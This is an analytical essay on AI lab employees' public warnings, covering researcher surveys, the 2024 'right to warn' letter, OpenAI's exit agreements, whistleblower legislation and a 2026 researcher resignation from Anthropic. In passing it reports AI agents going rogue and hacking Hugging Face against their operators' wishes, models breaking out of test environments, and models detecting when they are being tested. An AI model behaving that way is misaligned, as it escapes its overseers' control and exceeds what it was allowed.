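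Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey. AI Impacts replies to objections in its *FAQ* and says that misunderstandings have led people to underrate how robust its methods are. Even with its low response rate, the survey is probably a better guide to the field than a list of signatories. A sample of people who came to an event about AI risk can be very misleading. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares its Harvard audience's median estimate before the speakers began, around 50%, with the researchers' 5% in 2023. The two groups answered slightly different questions more than two years apart, but the paper says self-selection probably explains part of the difference.

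In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 214 of 272 experts, or 79%, completed all three rounds of a Delphi study, a method in which experts usually see how the group has answered and can revise their views. The 79% shows that few people dropped out, but it is not a response rate because it leaves out those who declined to start. The organisers recruited people from different professions and regions to get a variety of expertise, rather than choosing them at random.

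Researchers disagree widely about the risk. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents to the December 2024 survey put it at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. Even a 1% chance of extinction might justify inspections, so the disagreement matters less to an official considering them than to one deciding whether to halt the technology and give up its benefits.

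*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in the newest survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is a bolder position than the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* took in July, although the same doubt applies about who chose to answer.

None of these surveys can show whether the researchers are right. The Forecasting Research Institute comes closer by asking experts and experienced forecasters for specific predictions about AI and measuring their accuracy over time. In late spring 2026, the institute asked about the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Insider.gr. A good record on smaller questions would be some reason to trust a forecaster's answer, though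 nobody has a record of predicting such catastrophes.

Surveys of published researchers also miss much of what distinguishes lab employees, since most people who publish at AI conferences have never seen an unreleased frontier model. *Pacing the Frontier* shows that more than a thousand employees of frontier companies would publicly support one request, but not what proportion of their colleagues agreed. Finding that out would require a secret ballot of randomly chosen lab staff. A modern version of Farrington Daniels's 1945 poll in Chicago could do this, with clearer questions, including whether people would stop work if their counterparts at other labs did the same.

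## The "right to warn" letter of 2024

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let their staff speak freely about risks. Most of them had worked at OpenAI, where a dispute had broken out that spring over the agreements departing employees had to sign.

### Departures and exit agreements

Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus* lists seven safety researchers who left OpenAI in the six months to mid-May. OpenAI reportedly fired one of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, for leaking. The best known were Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and Jan Leike, who together led the Superalignment team, which sought ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded the team within days of their departure. Sutskever wrote that he was confident the company would build safe AI. Leike at first wrote only "I resigned", but then added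 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as NBC Los Angeles reports.

In August, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the staff who had worked on long-term risks had left OpenAI within several months. However, Kokotajlo was by then a prominent critic of the company, and some of the staff may have left because it had closed their team.

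Few of those who left said much about why. On 17 May, Piper (2024) offered an explanation for their silence in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. She had seen the exit agreement, in which departing employees promised never to criticise OpenAI or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who declined to sign, or who signed and broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars. Departing employees usually lose only their unvested shares.

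Five days later Vox published some of the documents. Former employees had 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their shares, and in two cases the paperwork expired after seven days. Most people gave in and signed, but one man consulted a lawyer and declined. OpenAI then warned him that he would be shut out of future tender offers, the occasional events where people can sell shares in a private company for cash. He would have kept his shares but might never have been able to sell them.

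Sam Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to vested equity and that OpenAI had never carried it out, but his signature was on the 2023 company documents that gave OpenAI the power to do so.

The agreements made it hard to learn anything from a former employee's silence. Suppose 60% of departing employees who were worried about safety would say so if free to, and 5% of the others would criticise the company for some other reason. Silence would then more than halve the odds that a person was worried. If 90% of each group had promised never to criticise the company, silence would lower those odds by less than 6%. Outsiders didn't know to correct for this until Piper's article.

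William Saunders, a member of the Superalignment team, resigned in February and replied "no comment" when asked why, according to Mowshowitz. But in *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders later explained that he had felt ignored by OpenAI's leaders and had lost trust in them. He had planned to leave quietly to avoid causing trouble for colleagues who thought it was worth staying. He wrote that the exit agreement "broke my trust completely".

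### What Kokotajlo stood to lose

Kokotajlo refused to keep working at OpenAI and left by 18 April because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI, meaning AI that can do most things a person can. He then declined to sign the exit agreement, a separate decision that required a further sacrifice.

In an online discussion started by the user simeon_c, Kokotajlo estimated that the equity he was giving up accounted for at least 85% of his family's net worth. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) valued the equity at nearly $2 million in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. If both figures are right, his family would have had at most about $350,000 left.

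This is strong evidence that Kokotajlo distrusted OpenAI. It is weaker evidence that he knew of a particular danger, because he wrote that he wanted to be able to criticise the company in future but wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. He could call OpenAI reckless, but the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined still barred him from publishing the test results or internal messages that might have shown whether he was right.

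Kokotajlo apparently lost nothing. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI also released them from their promises not to criticise it, except for the few to whom it had made the same promise. Kokotajlo could not have known this when he declined to sign, so the outcome does not make his decision any less convincing.

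Before OpenAI backed down, simeon_c had suggested that donors compensate Kokotajlo, partly to encourage others to follow his example. If former employees could count on compensation, doing so would cost them less and would therefore be weaker evidence of their sincerity. But more of them would be free to speak, and outsiders might well learn more from their statements than from their sacrifices.

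OpenAI changed its terms six days after Piper's first article. People could object to the agreements without trusting a former employee's judgement about the future, because reporters had the documents. Current staff were also angry, since most of their pay was at stake.

### The letter and its four principles

The letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), appeared on 4 June. Eleven of its thirteen signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two at Google DeepMind. Five were still at their companies and eight had left. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

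The signatories argued that AI companies have a lot of non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work, and how serious the risks are. The companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with anyone else. Employees were among the few people who could hold them to account, but confidentiality agreements stopped employees from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

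The signatories therefore asked companies to commit to four principles. The first was to stop making or enforcing agreements that ban criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". OpenAI had already conceded most of this, but the principle would also bar companies from excluding critics from tender offers. OpenAI had said only that it didn't expect to do that.

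The second principle was a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that OpenAI had set up an anonymous hotline, but a company hotline would meet this demand only if complaints could also reach people outside the company.

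Under the third principle, companies would support open criticism and let staff raise concerns in public, as long as the staff protected trade secrets. For example, an engineer could say that her employer was rushing its safety tests and keep the tests themselves confidential.

Under the fourth principle, which went furthest, a company would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. The signatories accepted that people should release no more than necessary and should try the anonymous process first once an adequate one existed. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go to the public.

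A company could reasonably object that each employee would decide for herself when a process had failed. An alarming test result might also help a competitor or someone who wanted to misuse the model. The signatories did not propose anyone to settle such disputes. But a company that accepted only the first three principles could listen to every warning, do nothing, and still keep the evidence secret.

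### A demand to speak

None of the signatories promised to stop work or asked anyone else to, so the letter was not a collective refusal. The five current employees kept their jobs. Some of the others had resigned over safety, but separately and before the letter. In Hirschman's terms, they had chosen exit and were now using voice to make voice easier for current employees.

Signing was also less risky for most former OpenAI employees than it would have been a month earlier, because the company had just released them from their non-disparagement promises. They might still have worried about being excluded from tender offers, since the company kept the right to decide who could take part. The four current OpenAI employees who signed anonymously evidently still saw some risk in being named.

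After OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, the vast majority of the company's employees threatened to quit unless he came back, and within days he did. They risked fairly little, because Altman had arranged for Microsoft to hire most of them. The threat also protected the value of their shares, which in Platformer's view was one of their reasons for wanting him back. By contrast, the employees who signed the 2024 letter were annoying their managers with no financial reward and no other company waiting to hire them all.

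### What the letter revealed

The letter contained no facts about any particular AI system. Kokotajlo made one specific claim in the accompanying New York Times article, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time. Platformer found the charges thin, but noted that the agreements the signatories were complaining about might explain why.

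That explanation is fair, but an outsider can't tell from it whether there is anything to hide. A researcher who wasn't allowed to describe frightening test results would complain, but a colleague who had seen nothing unusual and just disliked secrecy could make the same complaint. People also already knew that AI companies have information about their products that the public lacks. The letter was good evidence that some insiders wanted more oversight, but outsiders could learn little from it about how dangerous the systems were.

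Saunders' essay, written while California was debating an AI safety bill, shows more clearly what employees can reveal when they are free to talk. He described the debate inside OpenAI over its Preparedness Framework, its rules for rating how dangerous its models are. The first draft did not say whether the company would release a model rated "Critical", the level for systems that could endanger humanity. A senior executive asked staff, in effect, whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several others argued for a commitment not to release such models unless the company could reduce the risk, and OpenAI agreed. However, the chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers, and many of those who had spoken up later left.

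Critics of OpenAI can cite this account as evidence that an executive was willing to consider releasing a model the company thought extremely dangerous, and defenders can cite it to show that employees could change company policy by objecting internally. Other people in the discussion could confirm or dispute it.

### The securities complaint and the Senate

On 1 July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers who had recently filed a formal complaint about OpenAI wrote to Gary Gensler, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main American regulator of financial markets. According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, they wanted the SEC to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from taking concerns to regulators. The law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto publicised the complaint on 13 July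 in a press release, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024).

The whistleblowers said OpenAI had broken an existing law, which a regulator could enforce, whereas the letter's signatories were mostly worried about risks that no law covered. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the complaint.

On 22 July five senators, led by Brian Schatz, asked Altman to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent bans on criticism. They also asked whether it would stop penalising employees who spoke out in other ways, such as excluding them from tender offers. On 1 August Grassley (2024), a Republican senator from Iowa, wrote to Altman that the agreements might be "stifling" employees who wanted to make legally protected disclosures to regulators.

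On 17 September Saunders testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. An investigator with access to the company's records could check this claim, unlike anything in the letter. The claim was probably more useful to the senators than his signature, although signing may have helped bring him to their attention.

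### Whistleblower laws

Grassley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, with support from both parties. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the bill would protect current and former employees and contractors from retaliation for reporting security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. The last category matters most to the letter's signatories because it includes dangers that are not illegal.

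The bill has not become law. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Grassley's bill, which may have been one of them, was still pending on 5 November. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new members take their seats in January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

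California acted sooner. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the bill Saunders had supported, but in September 2025 he signed a narrower one, SB 53, whose whistleblower provisions took effect on 1 January 2026. They protect employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. But the law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. A researcher working to make the next model more capable would probably not qualify, even though she might be the first to notice a problem.

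Congress could still override some of California's rules. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft federal bill that would suspend for three years state laws regulating AI model development. It is unclear whether the suspension would cover employee protections. One of the bill's two sponsors, Representative Jay Obernolte, also supports the federal whistleblower bill.

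The federal bill and SB 53 protect people who raise concerns with officials or with managers inside the company. Neither gives similar protection to people who go to journalists, as the third and fourth principles would. An official might therefore receive a detailed warning that the public never hears about.

Even a protected employee may struggle to prove retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the firing and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and her former colleagues may decide that speaking up is too risky.

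### How much lawmakers owed to the letter

There is little evidence that lawmakers acted because of the letter. Before it appeared, OpenAI had changed its exit terms and California's senate had passed SB 1047, which included whistleblower protections. Grassley cited the SEC complaint in his own letter to Altman and wrote that he had been warning about restrictive agreements for over a decade.

The federal bill does address the legal gap that the signatories described, since it would protect people who report dangers that are not illegal. But Congress had an older model to follow in the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which protects federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", whether or not anyone has broken the law.

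Campaigners give the letter more credit. Sayidali and colleagues begin their case for stronger federal protection with Kokotajlo's choice and the thirteen signatories. This shows that the story is still useful for persuading legislators, but it doesn't show that the story persuaded those who wrote the bill. The letter probably helped most by explaining the gap in the law simply and making some former employees known to politicians who wanted witnesses.

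Congress can also question insiders without a new law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and that the incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. A committee can subpoena employees, and a private confidentiality agreement generally doesn't excuse a witness from answering. It could also call people who would never have signed a letter.

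## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". By the next afternoon his post had more than 100 million views. No earlier resignation over AI safety had come close to that, so Coxon's is the best case so far for studying what happens when a great many people hear about a refusal.

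Coxon was 27 and British. He had won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and studied mathematics at Cambridge, according to Globes (2026). For three years he had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026) reports that a former colleague called him a "normal researcher" who understood the risks about as well as his peers did and had never been their loudest critic. Few people would have predicted his resignation, which makes it more informative than a lifelong opponent's would have been. However, the worry wasn't new to him. He had read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about how AI could threaten humanity, while at school.

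### What Coxon claimed

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) describes the accusations in Coxon's post. Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful. He said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions. He had evidently considered the objection that a lab can replace anyone who leaves, and didn't think it was a reason to stay quiet.

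Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on them, and that private firms shouldn't decide alone whether to develop such powerful systems. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not call the safety work fake.

In an interview the next day, reported in Axios' *Scoop*, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He added that models now routinely detect when someone is testing them. He told The New York Times, in an article carried by The Irish Times, that leaving was "mostly a gradual emotional thing" until something snapped.

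The resignation was therefore evidence of how fast Coxon thought AI was improving and of how worried his colleagues were, not a sign that Anthropic had broken its own safety rules.

Coxon gave a more specific reason two months later. On 13 November he wrote that a chart in Anthropic's presentation to investors had been a major factor in his decision, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida* (2026). The chart tracks the company's "compute multiplier" for pretraining from July 2024 to October 2026. A multiplier of 4 means Anthropic can train the same model with a quarter of the computing power. On the chart's scale, steady percentage growth would appear as a straight line. Coxon thought the chart showed the multiplier's growth speeding up, and that Anthropic could already retrain Mythos, its breakthrough model of that spring, with a fraction of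 the original computing power.

Other researchers disagreed about whether the chart meant anything. Its vertical axis has no numbers, and according to a footnote, the points rest on internal approximations and are only illustrative. Omar Khattab of MIT thought the footnote left the chart with no content, while a former Anthropic employee called it standard legal wording. Coxon wished he could discuss the absolute figures but said he would not break his confidentiality agreement.

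Anthropic did not comment on the chart. If it is genuine, Coxon could not publish the most relevant thing he knew in September, and outsiders saw a rough outline of it only because Anthropic was selling shares. From his resignation, they had learned that an insider was alarmed, but they could not check why.

### What he gave up

Coxon told Axios that Anthropic's employees must stay six months before any of their shares vest, and he left after four. He did not say what the shares were worth. Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026) reports that most of his former colleagues became multimillionaires when the company went public in November. But many had received shares years earlier, when the company was worth far less, so their fortunes are a poor guide to what a newcomer lost.

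Coxon's decision to leave two months early has received more attention than it deserves, because waiting until November would have saved only the first instalment of his shares. He would still have given up the later instalments and his salary. The early date mainly shows that he found two more months of the work harder to bear than losing that first instalment.

Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, which may have made the loss easier to bear. They could be worth a lot of money if the company goes public in 2027 as planned, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). At Stanford University on 9 November he called them "blood money", but made clear he meant to keep them because he liked money. People on social media ridiculed him, and a few days later he promised to donate their full value to AI safety organisations. If he keeps the promise, it may well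 cost him more than leaving Anthropic did. But he made it under public pressure, so it is weak evidence of what he believed in September.

Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI. Even if talk of doom makes AI companies look valuable, as a critic might argue, those shares on balance gave him a reason to keep quiet, because he had accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly and any rules that slowed it down would probably have reduced their value.

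### The audience compared with earlier departures

Several better-known or more senior people had left AI companies with public warnings before Coxon did. The view counts for Leike and Sharma come from Lichtenberg. Those for Coxon come from Huamani (2026), *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, and Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*.

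| Who left | Company and date | Public explanation | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, May 2023 | Wanted to speak freely about AI's risks | Spoke to The New York Times |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had come second to products | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | The world was "in peril" from AI and other risks | About 1 million in 48 hours |
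| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, February 2026 | Objected to the company's plans for advertising | Wrote an essay in The New York Times |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | The labs were risking everyone's lives | Over 100 million overnight, over 170 million by the next week |

These counts are not strictly comparable. Sharma's covers only two days, so his final total must be higher. Huamani writes that Coxon reached more than 100 million people, but X counts a view each time someone sees a post, and many people will have seen this one more than once. But these problems can't explain why Coxon had nearly thirty times as many views as Leike, or about a hundred times as many as Sharma in the first two days.

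Fame and seniority can't explain it either. Hinton was one of the most eminent computer scientists in the world, and Leike and Sharma had both led safety teams. Hitzig's case is less relevant because she worried that ChatGPT might manipulate its users rather than kill them.

Part of the explanation may be that Coxon was easier to understand. Leike criticised one company's priorities in words that could apply to a careless company in another industry, although Lichtenberg calls his post "nearly identical" to Coxon's. Sharma didn't give a specific reason for leaving, and Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) called his letter cryptic. Coxon told readers that the people building AI thought it could kill them within about four years. Hinton had been almost as blunt, though, when he put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 20%.

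### Did the sacrifice make the post spread?

News of the forfeited shares can't explain the first surge in views. Huamani had already reported an audience of more than 100 million on the afternoon of 9 September, and the count had passed 115 million by the time Axios reported that Coxon had given up his shares. Only about a third of the 170 million views came after that, and many of those would presumably have come anyway.

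Readers knew from the start that Coxon had left his job. But Leike and Sharma had left theirs too, and Daniel Kokotajlo had risked most of his family's wealth in 2024 without causing anything like this reaction. The costly-signal theory concerns how far people should believe a warning they hear, and a sacrifice may have little effect on how many people hear it. Coxon's sacrifice may have made him more convincing to the journalists and legislators who later looked into his story.

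### Colleagues who backed him

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that Coxon was correct. Stanciuc's article quoted him at about half past midnight San Francisco time. Hubinger estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, added that more senior employees were more concerned. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Hubinger's support made the warning "vastly more explosive".

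Coxon's most startling claim was about what other people believed. Giving up his shares could show that he was worried, but only his colleagues could confirm that they were worried too. Hubinger confirmed that he was, without leaving his job. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind soon spoke up as well.

Axios reports that many people dismissed Hubinger's reply as a communications blunder or as fear marketing before Anthropic's stock market listing. Marketing does not easily explain the second half of his statement, because a company has little to gain from telling investors that it has no plan for controlling what it is building.

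It is hard to say how much of the surge Hubinger caused, as he may have replied because the post was already spreading.

### An audience ready to listen

When her NPR host asked what was different this time, Huo (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns*, pointed to that summer's incidents. More than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents had gone rogue, and some had hacked Hugging Face. The agents' transcripts showed they understood that people didn't want them to do this. Anthropic had also disclosed that its models had broken out of their test environments. Sharma resigned before these incidents and Coxon after them, which would help explain why their audiences were so different.

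*Pacing the Frontier* came out soon after OpenAI disclosed the breach but got far less attention than Coxon's resignation, so the breach alone wasn't enough to draw that attention. A request for tools to slow automated AI research is much harder to explain to a friend than a man quitting his job because he thinks AI might kill everyone.

Many people also disliked AI companies for reasons unrelated to extinction. Lichtenberg reports that several pollsters saw opinion turn against data centres in February and March 2026, just as Sharma was leaving. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about higher electricity rates. People who already blamed the companies for rising electricity bills may have been quicker to believe they were reckless in other ways.

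On the day Coxon resigned, according to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters that one of its models had made a mathematical breakthrough and that the company had begun training a much more powerful one. Anthropic was preparing for one of the largest stock market listings in history. Mint's *Anthropic researcher quits over industry’s rush to build self-improving AI* said this made Coxon's departure especially awkward.

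Luck and imitation probably helped too. Once a post has spread widely, people share it partly because others are discussing it. CNN, CBS and Fox News interviewed Coxon, the singer Sheryl Crow mentioned him on Instagram, and the gossip site TMZ asked the actor Matt Damon about human extinction. Coxon's later post about the investor chart had little more than a million views, even though he was already famous and had something more specific to say. People may have grown tired of the subject or found the chart too technical, but the difference suggests that the size of his September audience depended little on how much evidence he offered.

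The summer's break-ins were probably the main reason Coxon's resignation attracted more interest than Sharma's. They explain the difference better than Coxon's sacrifice does, and they made his warning easier to believe for people who knew nothing about him. Hubinger's reply then made it difficult to dismiss Coxon as one disgruntled employee. One case isn't enough to tell how much each factor contributed, or whether the next resignation will attract as much interest.

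### What the polls show

A burst of polling followed Coxon's resignation, but Reuters/Ipsos was one of the few pollsters that had asked the same question shortly before it. In the four days to 20 September, 39% of its respondents said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. This was the highest share since the question was first asked in March. However, the September poll had only 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was about as large, chance alone could produce a three-point difference.

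Other polls from that month show widespread concern, but they don't show that it was new. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a Politico survey of 2,064 adults, taken between 13 and 15 September, in which 63% thought there was at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Respondents favoured pausing development by 48% to 31%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most people wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it, partly because they thought America had to compete with China. In an October poll reported in Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 64% said AI was developing too fast.

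Many Americans already held such views. In October 2025, 53% of respondents to a Yahoo/YouGov poll thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025). But Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that only 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct when The Argument polled them in early summer 2026. The two pollsters questioned different groups of people in different words, which can easily change results more than any news story, so fear probably didn't halve in those months. For the same reason, the difference between either figure and September's 63% doesn't measure Coxon's effect.

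Public concern about AI was also growing before he resigned. YouGov had found growing concern in 2025 that AI would end the human race. In Quinnipiac University (2026) polling, the share of adults who said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. Even a clear rise in September might have been part of this trend, or a response to the chief executives who called for a slowdown that month. Reuters/Ipsos found that 69% of respondents had followed the news about those calls.

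Coxon may have had more effect on how much people cared about the danger than on how many believed in it. In Jain's poll, more than a quarter of voters thought that AI would probably end humanity, but only 6% named it as one of their two most important issues. Voters who believed in the danger but didn't prioritize it needed a reason to think about it when deciding how to vote, not more evidence, and weeks of television coverage could have given them that reason. A pollster could have tested this by repeating the question about priorities in late September.

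### What politicians and chief executives said

Politicians in both American parties responded within days, which had not happened after any of the earlier resignations. Lichtenberg reports that Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Representative Ro Khanna told The New York Times that it was a wake-up call and that Congress should create an agency to regulate AI. Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley called for investigations. In Britain, a former Treasury minister proposed a treaty on superintelligence.

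That week, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis soon agreed. According to The Irish Times, employees at several labs had used the reaction to Coxon's post to press their executives for a pause.

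Much of the industry's position predated Coxon's resignation. In June, Anthropic had proposed a collective slowdown, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) noted at the time. Nolan reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had supported both voluntary steps and binding rules in a blog post on 6 September, two days before Coxon resigned. Coxon probably made the executives speak sooner and more forcefully than they otherwise would have. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #81* that the executives' statements added to the surge of public attention that his post had started.

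The executives' promises were also conditional, as each was willing to slow down if the others did. Two people told The New York Times that the companies feared breaking antitrust law by agreeing among themselves to pause.

Altman also told Fortune that it would be unwise for OpenAI to go public in 2026, mainly because of growing concern about safety. Globes asked whether Coxon had stopped the listing or only prompted OpenAI to announce a delay it had already planned. The second is more likely, since Nolan had reported on 9 September that the timetable had slipped towards 2027. Anthropic continued with its listing.

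### Binding action

Coxon's post came at a bad time for legislation, because the House of Representatives was starting a seven-week recess. Understanding AI predicted that no AI bill would pass before the new year. Six companies signed an AI safety accord with the White House at the end of September, but it was voluntary.

Voters did make some binding decisions at the midterm elections on 3 November, mostly about data centres. They backed restrictions or rejected new projects in 44 of the 45 local votes with complete counts, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85*. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) adds that 21 of the measures that passed were in Ohio, and that some only changed zoning or approval rules. The campaigns had concentrated on noise, pollution and electricity bills, which had little to do with Coxon's concerns. A company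 that can't build in one state can also build in another, or find ways to train better models with the computers it has.

The congressional results are harder to interpret, and a legislator could find support in them for almost any view of AI. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but the question combined the two subjects, and more people named the cost of living and government corruption. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that voters elected 10 of the 17 congressional candidates supported by Public First, which favours stricter regulation and is partly funded by Anthropic. They also elected 41 of the 48 supported by Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, though many of those were in safe seats.

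The Democrats' victory at least made investigations more likely. Senator Ed Markey joked that technology executives would have to plant new forests to supply the paper for all the subpoenas (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, 2026). Hawley backed a national moratorium on data centres (The Week, *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*, 2026). However, International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* did not expect sweeping federal legislation on AI soon.

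### Whether attention lasted

Interest in Coxon faded within weeks, but people kept arguing about AI risk, largely because of new events. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and by the end of the day investors valued the company at about $1.3 trillion. Coxon joined a protest outside its San Francisco headquarters calling for a ban on AI that can build its own successors. He told the news agency AFP that the problem was now political rather than technical, and that only political action would slow the companies down.

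The following week's *AI Safety Newsletter* led with accusations that Anthropic had been reckless and covered lawsuits over AI systems that had escaped their developers' control. On 26 November, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* described senators' calls for action and OpenAI's proposal to measure how fast the labs' models were improving, which OpenAI hoped would help pace development. By then OpenAI had released two more models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, whose capabilities Mowshowitz had not yet reviewed.

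## What researchers lose in knowledge and credibility after they leave

A researcher can resign from a company in protest only once, and she then loses access to the information that made her protest worth hearing. When Jacob Coxon protested outside Anthropic's headquarters in November 2026, he had been gone for about ten weeks. He could describe the company as it was in early September, but he could no longer study its new models.

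A researcher who resigns over a worrying test result in March won't see a much worse one if it arrives in June, and she will have no job left to give up over it. Had she waited, her refusal would have been better informed. But in June she might expect to learn still more by September, and a researcher who keeps waiting for stronger evidence never refuses. She could join another lab and leave that one too, although it would probably hesitate to hire someone who had accused her last employer of endangering everybody.

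### How inside knowledge ages

In an earlier example, one researcher's resignation raised an outsider's estimate of the chance that her lab's system was high-risk from 10% to 53%. Suppose the lab then trains a new system, with a 50% chance that its risk is the same as the old one's because the lab used similar methods, and a 50% chance that so much has changed that the resignation is no guide to it. The outsider's estimate for the new system is halfway between 53% and 10%, or about 31%. If the same odds apply to each later system, the estimate falls to 21% and then to 15%. If the lab trains several models a year, the estimate could fall that far before a legislature finishes its hearings.

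Knowledge of how executives respond to warnings probably stays accurate longer than knowledge of what their models can do. William Saunders had been gone from OpenAI for seven months when he told senators that engineers there could have stolen its most advanced models. OpenAI might have fixed the security weaknesses by then, but if he was right, the senators still learned that it had tolerated them for long periods.

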